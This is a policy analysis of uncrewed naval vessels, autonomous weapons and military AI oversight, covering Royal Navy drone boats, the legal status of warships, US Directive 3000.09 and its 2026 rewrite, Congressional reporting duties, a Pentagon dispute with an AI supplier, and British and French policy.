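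### The Royal Navy's squadron and the Type 91

Britain has started with small boats and a conventional chain of command. On 5 November 2026 the Royal Navy commissioned the 1st Autonomous Squadron in Portsmouth, under Commander Helen Coxon. Its roughly 180 people, as many as on a Type 23 frigate, work in two watches so that the squadron can operate around the clock. Its first boats are Rattler training boats and Kraken K3 Scouts, according to *Royal Navy commissions its first autonomous squadron* (Allison, 2026). At the ceremony, operators steered both types around the harbour from a control hub.

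"Uncrewed" boats still need many people, as the size of the squadron shows. In March the Navy ordered 20 Krakens as testbeds for £12.3 million, or about £615,000 each (Royal Navy, *Navy to buy 20 uncrewed boats as testbeds for future operations*, 2026). If the squadron ran only those 20, it would have nine people per boat. Not all of them steer, since the squadron also develops tactics and brings new craft into service (Bahtic, *Royal Navy establishes first autonomous squadron as hybrid fleet takes shape*, 2026). Still, the boats do more to keep sailors out of danger than to reduce the number needed.

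The squadron is still moving from trials to operations. No Royal Navy warship had launched and recovered a K3 until December 2026 (Singsit, *Royal Navy completes first shipboard launch and recovery of K3 USV*, 2026). The BBC expected the boats to deploy operationally for the first time within months (Fox and Lion, *Royal Navy Commissions First Autonomous Boat Squadron*, 2026). Accounts of the commissioning mention front-line operations but no weapons. The UK government's *The Defence Investment Plan* (June 2026) goes further, saying that the drone boats the government is funding for a multinational mission in the Strait of Hormuz are to "sense, track, identify, and defeat" threats. It doesn't explain how they would defeat a threat or who would give the order.

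The Type 91 is a much bigger step, but so far it is only a plan. The government aims to have a prototype of this uncrewed, missile-carrying vessel in service by 2030. From the early 2030s, Type 91s would sail with uncrewed radar vessels and a crewed ship, the Common Combat Vessel, described in the plan as the "central brain" because it would connect and control the others. Together they would eventually replace Britain's air-defence destroyers, which start to retire in 2035. Thomas (2026) says in *Exposing the flaw in the UK's Type 91 drone ships* that the launch system the Type 91 needs may not exist yet.

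On a destroyer, the radar, the missiles and the officer who decides whether to fire them are all in one hull. The new arrangement would spread them across three or more vessels, joined by radio links that an enemy will try to jam. The officer on the Common Combat Vessel would have the same few seconds as a destroyer captain to judge an incoming missile. If the link to a Type 91 failed at that point, its missiles would either be useless or have to fire without a person's approval. If they were useless, the crewed ship could be lost. Firing without approval would make the Type 91 an autonomous weapon system, with nobody aboard to stop it. The government has to choose between these outcomes before it settles the design, but the plan leaves the choice open.

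### Attack drones launched from ships

Warships have also begun to launch one-way attack drones, which fly into their targets. In December 2025 the US Navy launched one, called LUCAS, from the USS Santa Barbara in the Persian Gulf. Britain tested its Nyan drone from an experimental ship off southern England in 2026, and in October it launched several from the carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth in the North Atlantic, as Bahtic reports.

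The Nyan is simpler than the drones that fly with fighters. Before launch, its crew programmes it to fly to a specific target, according to the Royal Navy (2026). A person chooses the target, as with an older cruise missile, and may have hours to check a fixed site such as a radar station. But the facts can change during the flight. A ship moving at 20 knots travels ten nautical miles in half an hour, so a drone can attack it only if someone sends updates or the drone searches for the ship on its own. Searching would bring back the problem of telling a warship from a ferry.

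| System | Armed? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Magura V5 and Sea Baby (Ukraine) | Yes, explosives; some carry other weapons | Used in combat |
| Rattler and Kraken K3 (UK) | No weapons announced at commissioning | In service; first operational deployment expected |
| Type 91 (UK) | Missiles | Planned; prototype due by 2030 |
| Medium vessels (US) | Depends on payload | Tested at sea; 30 ordered |
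| Nyan (UK) | The drone is the weapon | Test launches from two ships |
| LUCAS (US) | The drone is the weapon | Test launch from a warship in 2025 |

### Can a vessel without a crew be a warship?

Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the 1982 treaty that governs most activity at sea, sets four conditions for a warship. It must belong to a state's armed forces and carry external marks showing its nationality. It must also be under the command of a commissioned officer whose name appears in the service list, and be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". An uncrewed vessel can easily meet the conditions on ownership and markings, so the argument is about the conditions on the commander and the crew.

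Those who think the vessel can qualify as a warship point out that Article 29 doesn't say where the commander and crew must be. Commander Coxon holds a commission, and the sailors at her control hub are under naval discipline. They read "manned" as "operated". The rule's history also supports their view. In 1907, states agreed similar conditions for merchant ships converted into warships, to prevent a return of privateers, the private armed ships they had outlawed in 1856. The conditions ensured that a state answered for every ship that fought in its name, and supporters argue that a disciplined crew ashore serves that purpose just as well. States already treat remotely piloted Reapers as military aircraft, although nobody is aboard.

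The argument against treating uncrewed vessels as warships starts from the ordinary meaning of the treaty's words. Its drafters had crewed ships in mind, and a vessel with nobody aboard is, in plain English, unmanned. Command is also a problem. A frigate has one captain, but one officer may command a whole squadron of drone boats while different people control each boat on each watch. A civilian version of this problem has come up in Portsmouth harbour, where a Royal Navy notice tells anyone planning a trial to give the qualifications of the people who will "at various times" count as an uncrewed vessel's master.

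Autonomy further weakens the case for warship status. A sailor steering a boat by video can fairly claim to be its crew, but it is much harder to argue that anyone is manning a vessel that has kept radio silence for two weeks and is setting its own course. A crewed submarine may be out of contact for as long, but its captain is aboard. The better view is that a remotely controlled vessel with a named commander can be a warship, but its claim to that status weakens the longer it operates without contact. Navies could strengthen the claim by naming one officer as commander of each armed vessel and recording every handover.

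Warships on the high seas are immune from the jurisdiction of every state but their own, so a foreign coastguard may not board or seize them. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the same immunity to ships that a government uses only for non-commercial service. An uncrewed naval vessel that doesn't qualify as a warship would therefore still be immune, as long as it counts as a ship, and very small craft may not. When China took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea in 2016, the Pentagon called it a sovereign immune vessel and demanded it back. China returned it five days later, but the legal question remained unsettled. In wartime, immunity wouldn't stop an enemy from sinking or capturing the vessel.

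The right to attack depends more directly on warship status. Under the traditional law of naval warfare, only warships may carry out attacks, stop and search merchant vessels or enforce a blockade. If a Type 91 were merely a government ship, its missile launches could be unlawful even against an enemy destroyer. One answer is to treat the uncrewed vessel, like a torpedo, as a weapon belonging to whoever controls it. Ukraine's exploding boats fit this description because armed forces ashore launch and aim them. A Type 91 fits it less well because it would patrol for weeks, fire its own missiles and return. Britain could also argue that the missiles belong to the crewed Common Combat Vessel and that the Type 91 is only a floating magazine, but that argument holds only if the crewed ship actually controls the launch.

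Warship status wouldn't guarantee human control of each shot. Article 29 requires a commander who is responsible for the ship, but it doesn't require that commander to approve targets. Some duties would also be hard for an uncrewed vessel to perform. After a battle at sea, the Second Geneva Convention requires the parties to take all possible measures to collect shipwrecked people, but a vessel with no crew or deck space may be able to do little more than report where they are.

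### Britain's unfinished classification

British regulators have approached the question as a matter of safety. Under the Ministry of Defence's *DSA03-DMR Guide to Regulation of Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2024), a committee decides whether each uncrewed craft is a "vessel" or "equipment" based on its size, speed, role, weapons, how it appears to other sailors and how far it operates from its controller. The more autonomous and distant the craft, the more evidence of safety its owners must supply.

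A vessel must follow the international rules for preventing collisions, and each registered vessel has a named accountable person. Registration also allows it to fly the White Ensign, the flag of British warships, which would help meet the marking requirement in Article 29. For equipment, the ministry decides case by case whether the collision rules apply. Where a craft can't comply with a rule written for crewed ships, its owners must show that it meets the rule's purpose at least as well. The argument for remote warships is similar, but the guide doesn't make it. The guide mentions the treaty's definition of a warship without analysing it, and refers anyone concerned about a craft's status outside British waters to the Navy's lawyers.

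According to the guide, an operator doesn't break the duty to help people in distress just because the vessel can't take them aboard. Once the operator knows about them, the operator must alert the authorities and may have to keep the vessel nearby to relay communications.

In October 2025 the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that the Defence Maritime Regulator was preparing options for a wider mandate, to be considered by April 2026 (Parallel Parliament's *Defence Safety Authority* (2025)). Five months after that date, Pollard said only that "work continues" on the framework for regulating and classifying uncrewed surface vessels (Allison's *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress* (2026)). He added that all the Royal Navy's autonomous craft already operate under defence maritime safety rules. The Navy commissioned its squadron two months later.

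Other governments will also find it hard to track what navies are buying. *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (2025), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, counts 60 development programmes for uncrewed surface and underwater craft in 17 countries, and describes difficulties in reporting armed ones to the UN's register of arms transfers. The register's warship category covers vessels of 500 tonnes or more, and smaller ones only if they can launch missiles or torpedoes at least 25 kilometres. A five-metre boat full of explosives falls outside that category, even though it can sink a patrol ship.

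## What does United States policy require, and who enforces it?

American policy on armed uncrewed systems depends more on who selects the targets than on a vessel's size or legal status. The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. They cover a weapon from design and testing to use in combat.

The directive is an order within the department rather than a law. Staff must follow it, but the department's leaders can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. It requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that it does not ban autonomous weapons, although news reports have often said it does.

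### Two approvals

A military service that wants an autonomous weapon normally needs two approvals. The first comes before formal development, around the time engineers finish a preliminary design. Three officials must agree: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The second comes before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Fielding means any operational use, so calling a weapon a prototype doesn't exempt it from this review.

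At the first review, the officials must verify that the design lets the people in charge of the weapon apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the central standard in American policy. The weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. The officials also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that it resists tampering and hacking. They need to see plans for realistic tests, plans for applying the department's ethical principles for AI, and a preliminary legal review.

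By the second review, the service must have tested the weapon in realistic conditions, including possible interference by an enemy. Operators need proper training, a display they can readily understand and clear steps for switching functions on and off. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The service also needs a system for spotting changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail. Lawyers must have completed their review.

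A working group that includes testers and lawyers supports the three officials. Horowitz, whose office wrote the 2023 version, told Breaking Defense that the group gathers information and the senior officials make the final decision. Any one of the three officials can block a weapon, which is a safeguard, but they all work for the department that is seeking it.

The service must submit an approved weapon for both reviews again if it changes the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets so much that they fall outside what the officials approved, or if it expects substantially different enemy countermeasures. This rule is important for uncrewed jets, whose software will change often. The people running the programme will usually be the first to judge whether an update is big enough to require new reviews.

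The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need", a phrase the directive doesn't define. Any reviewing official can request a waiver, which removes the need for the reviewers' approval. The separate rules on testing and obeying the law of war still apply.

### A ship's gun, a combat jet and an attack drone

Many weapons are exempt from senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they defend crewed ships or occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks, or if they defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. In both cases, the supervised weapons may target only "materiel", which broadly means equipment. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment are also exempt.

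| Weapon and use | Likely category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun in automatic mode, defending a crewed warship from missiles | Operator-supervised | No |
| The same gun defending an uncrewed vessel, with a remote supervisor | Operator-supervised | No |
| CCA that can attack only aircraft its pilot has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| CCA that can attack any hostile fighter in an area | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
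| One-way drone sent to a radar station chosen by a person | Semi-autonomous | No |
| One-way drone that searches for any enemy radar | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

The exemption for the ship's gun makes sense because the gun fires at incoming weapons, sailors will die if they wait too long, and navies have decades of experience with it. But air defence crews have also shot down an airliner and a friendly fighter by mistake. The exemption depends on the weapon's intended target, and a mistaken identification can lead it to hit something else.

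A supervised weapon on a crewed ship is exempt only when it defends against a sudden or massed attack, but the exemption for defending an uncrewed vessel has no such condition. In this respect, a navy has more freedom to fire automatically when no sailors are in danger, which is odd.

Depending on its modes, a CCA could be exempt from senior review throughout its service or need both approvals. The Air Force calls the aircraft semi-autonomous. If its software could also hunt for targets in an area, the aircraft would still be exempt as long as nobody intended to use that ability. If a later update made hunting an approved way of fighting, the aircraft would need both reviews. Commanders in the field may not use an exempt weapon outside the terms of its exemption without specific approval, so under the directive a pilot's commander couldn't lawfully switch on a hunting mode just because the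 pilot was overloaded.

However, someone outside the programme would have to notice. The directive calls for acquisition rules that make officials record why a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding, but it doesn't require them to publish that record. A careful record would help an investigator compare the promised use with the actual use, but it wouldn't let the public check the classification before a war.

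How the directive classifies an attack drone depends on how broad the operator's order is. The Israeli Harpy, which can find and attack enemy radars by itself, was arguably an autonomous weapon in the early 1990s, according to Just Security. Having an operator watch a Harpy-like drone wouldn't exempt it, because the exemptions for lethal supervised weapons cover only defence. A drone that an operator steers by hand all the way to the target may fall outside the directive, which excludes manually guided munitions.

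Just Security also mentions Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis, which could eventually become fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied that it is developing such weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. So outsiders can't tell how many weapons the three officials have reviewed or refused.

### The rewrite that President Trump ordered

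The requirement for human judgment appears to remain in force. In March 2026, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned that a Pentagon AI memo issued in January had "apparently removed" it. But the Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as current policy when it updated its primer at the end of March. In June, President Trump ordered an update of the directive, which suggests he thought it was still in effect.

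The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, until 3 September (90 days) to issue the update and required him to review it every year. By early December the Pentagon didn't appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the latest one available to the public.

The memorandum gives some idea of what a new version might look like. It requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. This is weaker than requiring human judgment before an attack, because someone could meet the requirement by correcting a system after its first mistaken strike. The memorandum's accountability section keeps commanders responsible "at every level of command" for duties concerning free speech, ideological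 bias, unlawful surveillance and privacy, but doesn't mention mistaken attacks.

Supporters can point to the memorandum's testing requirements, its respect for the chain of command and its stated aim of reducing harm to civilians. Critics include the privacy group EPIC, whose *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying lip service to constitutional rights.

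Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, worried more about American troops. In a June letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and systems that recommend targets. He argued that an accident could lead allies to withdraw the right to use their bases or airspace. That would give an enemy a reason, he said, to provoke an accident by manipulating hastily fielded systems. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that he objected to the "compressed" timetable. Ninety days is a short time to rewrite a policy on weapons that take years to test, though missing the deadline may have given the staff more time.

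### Why AI advisers can escape the rules

Gallego was right to include systems that recommend targets, because the directive may not cover them. It excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". An AI adviser at a headquarters, such as Maven, does not fire weapons. Staff could use such software to find a building, rank it above others and pair it with a bomb, without the software going through the directive's tests or reviews.

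Whether the directive covers targeting software depends on where the software is installed. A semi-autonomous weapon can include software that identifies and ranks targets, so the directive would cover a threat-ranking program built into a destroyer's weapon system. It might not cover similar software ashore, even if that software had more influence on what the destroyer attacked.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published after the June memorandum, proposes closing the gap by treating the AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. Officials would then have to examine the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. The definition would need a limit, because weather forecasts and fuel records also influence an attack, and a weather program should not need review by three senior officials. A workable rule could cover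 software that nominates, identifies or ranks targets, or estimates harm to civilians.

Even then, an adviser that left the choice of target to a person would probably count as semi-autonomous and stay exempt from senior review. The main gain would be that the directive's rules on testing, training and displays would apply to it. Those rules require that operators can understand a system's limits and see its status clearly, and a staff officer reading a ranked list of targets needs both.

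Other rules cover advisers with varying force:

| Rule | What it means for an AI adviser | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | People who use its advice must still verify targets and limit civilian harm | Law |
| AI ethical principles of 2020 | It should have defined uses, tests, traceable methods and a way to switch it off | Department policy |
| Rules of engagement and targeting procedures | They determine who may approve a strike and on what authority | Military orders, which can change during a war |
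| National security AI policy ordered in June 2026 | It should set governance and reporting rules | Executive policy |

The law of war is the most binding of these, but it regulates what people do with the advice and doesn't specify an acceptable error rate for the software. The ethical principles come closer because they call for testing within well-defined uses, but they set no numerical standards or penalties. The June memorandum also rescinded its Biden-era predecessor and the accompanying guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. Unless the new policy restores something similar, the government has dropped one of its few specific limits on AI advisers.

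Some members of Congress want their own controls on how the military uses AI for targeting and planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, said that AI in mission and target planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum". He also warned that overly tight controls would make the military miss opportunities. Another expert in the article gave the best reason to treat planning software as a separate risk. In ordinary planning, many people with different expertise check one another, but it can be almost impossible to find out how an AI reached its plan.

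### What counts as appropriate?

American officials have defended the word "appropriate" because it is flexible. In a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the government argued that the right level of human judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. For example, a staff can spend days planning a strike on a fuel depot, but a ship's captain may have seconds to stop an incoming missile. Requiring a person to approve every shot would be reasonable for the depot, but it could delay the ship's defense long enough for the missile to sink it.

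According to the Congressional Research Service, the standard requires human involvement in broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It doesn't require a person to control the weapon by hand. Horowitz complains that officials and commentators often cite a requirement for a human in the loop that American policy has never contained. Requiring "human judgment" doesn't guarantee that a person will approve each target, although officials have encouraged that misunderstanding by speaking loosely about humans in the loop.

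Human Rights Watch and other campaigners object that a standard this flexible sets no minimum. Suppose a commander sends an armed vessel to spend two weeks sinking any enemy missile boat it finds in a square of sea 100 miles across. The commander has decided how, when, where and why to use it. The vessel also meets the directive's limits on time and area, which only have to match what the commander intended. Three reviewers might reject the plan for good reasons, but another three could approve it without contradicting the standard.

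The campaigners are right about the phrase, but the directive as a whole has more substance. Reviewers can reject a weapon because its operators don't understand it, because its display is confusing or because nobody has tested it against a clever enemy. These grounds for refusal are useful, but they mainly protect commanders from weapons that behave unexpectedly. They do less to restrain a commander who recklessly orders the use of a weapon that works.

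The officials' argument is a good reason not to set one level of human judgment for every weapon, but the directive already sorts weapons into categories and could set a minimum for each. For example, it could require a person to select every target in a planned attack on a building without requiring the same for the ship's gun. The 2023 revision set no such minimums. It lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and the working group, but it imposed no major new limits on autonomous weapons, according to Breaking Defense.

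Just Security recommends keeping the directive's structure and tightening its definitions. It says the Pentagon should clarify how tightly bound a "specific target group" must be, because it is unclear who would answer for an unlawful attack if the group scattered after a commander gave approval. The Pentagon should also decide how to treat AI agents used in military operations. Both changes would help officials categorize weapons correctly, but a commander still couldn't tell from a weapon's category how much judgment is enough.

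### Pressure to move faster

The directive's reviewers now work for leaders who treat slowness as a danger. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation. A summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), describes them as an agenda for "wartime speed". The main memorandum is the AI strategy (2026) of the Department of War, now a second name for the Pentagon. It aims for "Military AI Dominance".

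The strategy set up seven leading projects. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, one project, Swarm Forge, looks for new tactics for fighting with and against drone swarms, and another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements that slow the delivery of AI unless Congress has written them into law. Directive 3000.09 is not a law, so the board might be able to waive some of its requirements, but it is unclear whether those include the senior reviews.

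A September memo on defences against drones applied the same thinking to safety reviews. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials who review and approve counter-drone equipment must treat delays as operational risks. Hegseth is right that delays are dangerous, because a base without defences is at risk every day it waits for approval. But a hasty approval is also an operational risk, and the harm may take months to appear. If managers count only the delays, officials have a strong incentive to approve equipment too quickly.

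The Pentagon has also cut staff at the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which judges whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. Under the directive, the office sets testing standards for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, approves the test plans for major programmes and decides what data the services must collect after the weapons enter service. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He argued that many of its functions were redundant and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year.

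The cut weakened the testers who don't answer to the people buying the weapon, though the services still test their own weapons. The independent testers' workload is also likely to grow, because CCAs can run software from several companies and will need new tests as that software changes.

In 2025 the Pentagon also moved to close its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and cut related jobs at military commands, a year before the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The centre's specialists studied how past operations had harmed civilians and advised commanders on how to avoid repeating the mistakes. Congress had written the centre into law in 2022, so the department couldn't abolish it alone, but with hardly any staff the centre can't do much. More faults will reach the field because there are fewer independent testers, and the military will learn less from the results because it also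 has fewer civilian-harm specialists.

### What Congress hears

Congress requires the Pentagon to report on the senior reviews but has not put the reviews themselves into law. A 2023 law requires the defense secretary to tell the defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain why. A 2024 law added an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029.

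The newest duty comes from the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which requires the secretary to report any waiver within 30 days, with the rationale, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. The law also covers waivers under any later version of the directive, and it added legal reviews to the annual report.

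These duties make it harder to abandon the policy in secret, but they don't let Congress stop a weapon in time. The committees may learn of a waiver 30 days after the deputy secretary grants it, when forces may already have used the weapon in many attacks. Officials can also avoid the senior reviews more easily, with no waiver to report, by classifying a weapon as semi-autonomous or by not treating an AI adviser as a weapon. If the Barrier Removal Board set a review aside under its own powers, officials might argue that this wasn't a waiver under the directive. Congress could prevent that argument by requiring notice whenever anyone skips a senior review under any authority.

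Several proposals in 2026 would go further. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would write into law requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons and military AI. Kirsten Gillibrand introduced another bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which uses the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill includes some of her provisions. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, these would turn parts of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. NOTUS adds that the draft calls for human judgment without describing what that means in practice, so it would preserve the directive's main weakness.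 The House Armed Services Committee's own draft includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

The incident reports may be the most valuable part, because a record of near misses would show which weapons and displays are causing problems now, whereas agreeing on a legal definition of human judgment would take years. Neither draft was law in mid-2026.

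*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a legal minimum decision window for autonomous lethal attacks. One advantage of a fixed period is that an inspector can measure it, but it would need an exception for ships defending themselves against missiles. An officer could also comply simply by waiting out a 30-second timer and then approving a target without having looked at the evidence.

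### May a supplier refuse?

Companies can also set limits by refusing to let the military use their products for certain purposes. In January Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of Maven, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

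In retaliation, Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the department to label the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The June memorandum covers all suppliers. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, as far as the law allows, although agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

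The Pentagon's best argument is that, during a war, a commander can't plan an operation around software that a company might switch off halfway through because it disapproves of the target. Voters can't remove the company's chief executive the way they can remove a president. Ukraine's experience with Starlink shows that this worry is plausible.

Anthropic argued that current AI models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A supplier knows its model's failures better than most buyers do, and refusing to sell a product for a use it can't handle is ordinary engineering caution. A limit that both sides sign before delivery is also very different from a hidden switch that a company can use during a battle, so the Pentagon could accept the limit and still ban the switch.

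"Any lawful use" also restricts the military less than it appears to, because American law doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons. The directive restricts them, but the department could loosen it at any time, and the wider use would still be lawful if it complied with the law of war. A contract limit would still apply after such a change. But contract limits are a poor substitute for public rules, because a company can't easily see how the military uses its model on secret networks, may weaken its terms to win business, and can be replaced by a less careful competitor.

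### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is reorganising the people who buy and use uncrewed systems. In July it put much of its uncrewed equipment, along with autonomy and swarming software, under a single manager, according to the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. It would be the twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026), and each service would set up its own command to work under it, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

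The Autonomous Warfare Command is still a plan, and formally creating it requires authorisation from Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the timetable set in a memo of 30 November. Officials are to discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress by the end of December, send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the legislation, according to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth might therefore be able to build much of the command without it.

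Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which would let it do some of the developing and buying that the services normally do. Special Operations Command already has such powers and also runs operations. This could help oversight because one commander would answer for a drone's design, training and use, and couldn't blame another organisation for a badly designed display. But the same commander would be under pressure to field drones quickly and would also make the initial decision on whether they counted as semi-autonomous.

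According to the memo, the command's mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems rapidly and win "the cost exchange", which means destroying more value than the systems cost. The mission statement doesn't mention human judgment. Under the 2023 directive, the command would still need the three senior officials' approval for autonomous weapons that aren't exempt. Congress could require that approval in the law that creates the command, and it has the most leverage to do so before the command exists.

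## What have other governments promised, alone and together?

The Pentagon has to tell Congress when it waives the senior reviews of an autonomous weapon. Most other governments have made their promises about human control in policy papers, speeches and statements to the UN, and few let anyone outside the defence ministry check whether they keep them. Several promises cover only weapons that attack by themselves, not AI advisers that propose targets to people.

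### Britain's "context-appropriate" standard

The Ministry of Defence set out British policy on military AI in June 2022 in a paper called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The paper's five principles cover effects on people, human responsibility, understanding of the technology, bias and harm, and reliability. The ministry requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and opposes any system that would operate without it.

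A person can be involved by supervising the weapon while it operates or by setting its limits beforehand. If an officer only sets limits for an armed vessel, such as a patrol area, a list of ship types and a deadline, the vessel may sink a ship that nobody has looked at. If the radio link to one of Britain's planned Type 91 missile vessels failed during an attack, the ministry could call it context-appropriate for the vessel either to hold its fire or to fire under rules that an officer had set that morning.

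The phrase has the same weakness as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". The British paper also lacks the American directive's list of weapons that need senior approval.

Ministers have also said that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any. It is hard to hold them to this because the government has no official definition of the term. In 2017 British military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no weapon could do at the time. But the Phalanx gun on the Royal Navy's destroyers is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definitions whenever it is in automatic mode.

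A House of Lords committee objected to this in its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*. It urged the government to define the term and proposed a definition close to the Pentagon's for an autonomous weapon, but limited to lethal force. The government declined. Officials had told the committee that such terms had acquired meanings beyond their literal ones, and that a narrow definition could soon be out of date. A definition tied to one technology does age badly, but the committee's depends on what the operator does. With it, Parliament could have asked whether a particular weapon qualified.

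### Who approves military AI in Britain

The ministry set out its working rules in JSP 936, a directive on "dependable" AI published in November 2024. (A JSP, or Joint Service Publication, is a set of internal rules for all the armed services.) JSP 936 covers AI across defence, from office software to weapons, so it applies to AI advisers that the American directive does not always cover.

Each major defence organisation, such as the Navy or the Air Force, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees how it applies the five principles. Project teams assess the ethical risks of what they are building. The organisation can approve lower-risk projects itself, but ministers or senior officials at the centre of the ministry must approve the riskiest ones.

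Britain's method of sorting projects by risk works better for AI advisers than the American method of sorting weapons by who selects the target. Software that ranks buildings for attack would not need senior review in the United States, but in Britain it could be referred to a minister. However, the British method depends on the project team rating the risk honestly, and the team usually wants its project to go ahead.

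Naming a senior officer also gives investigators someone to question about a badly tested system, but it doesn't settle who is accountable for a particular strike. That officer may have approved the software two years earlier, and the commander who used it may have had no part in that decision.

JSP 936 binds staff as an internal order, and the ministry can rewrite it without a vote in Parliament. Britain's duty to review new weapons is firmer because it comes from a treaty. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires Britain to check whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Military lawyers carry out these weapons reviews. The ministry has published an account of how the reviews work but doesn't publish their results, so an outsider can't learn whether the lawyers attached conditions to a drone's autonomous modes.

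Parliament can question ministers, hold inquiries and refuse money. But no British statute requires the Ministry of Defence to report its approvals of autonomous weapons, whereas American law requires such reports from the Department of Defense. The Lords committee warned that Parliament's oversight depends on getting information early enough to anticipate problems. The committee itself had to work largely from public evidence. The Lords had set it up for a single inquiry, and it disbanded after reporting.

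The ministry may not always have the information itself. In November 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported that the ministry, in answer to a freedom of information request, said it keeps no central record of where staff use AI in writing policy and leaves them to verify the output themselves. This does not show that AI in weapons or targeting systems goes untracked, but it does matter for the rules that govern them. A civil servant might ask a language model to summarise legal advice for a policy on armed drones, and the summary might leave out a condition. If that mistake reached the policy, nobody could easily trace its source or find other documents with the same problem.

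### France, Germany and Australia

France has renounced fully autonomous weapons but wants partly autonomous ones. Florence Parly, then the defence minister, said in 2019 that France would not entrust decisions of life and death to a machine acting beyond all human control. In April 2021 the ministry's ethics committee defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own operating rules beyond the framework it was given, and can decide to act without any assessment of the situation by the military command.

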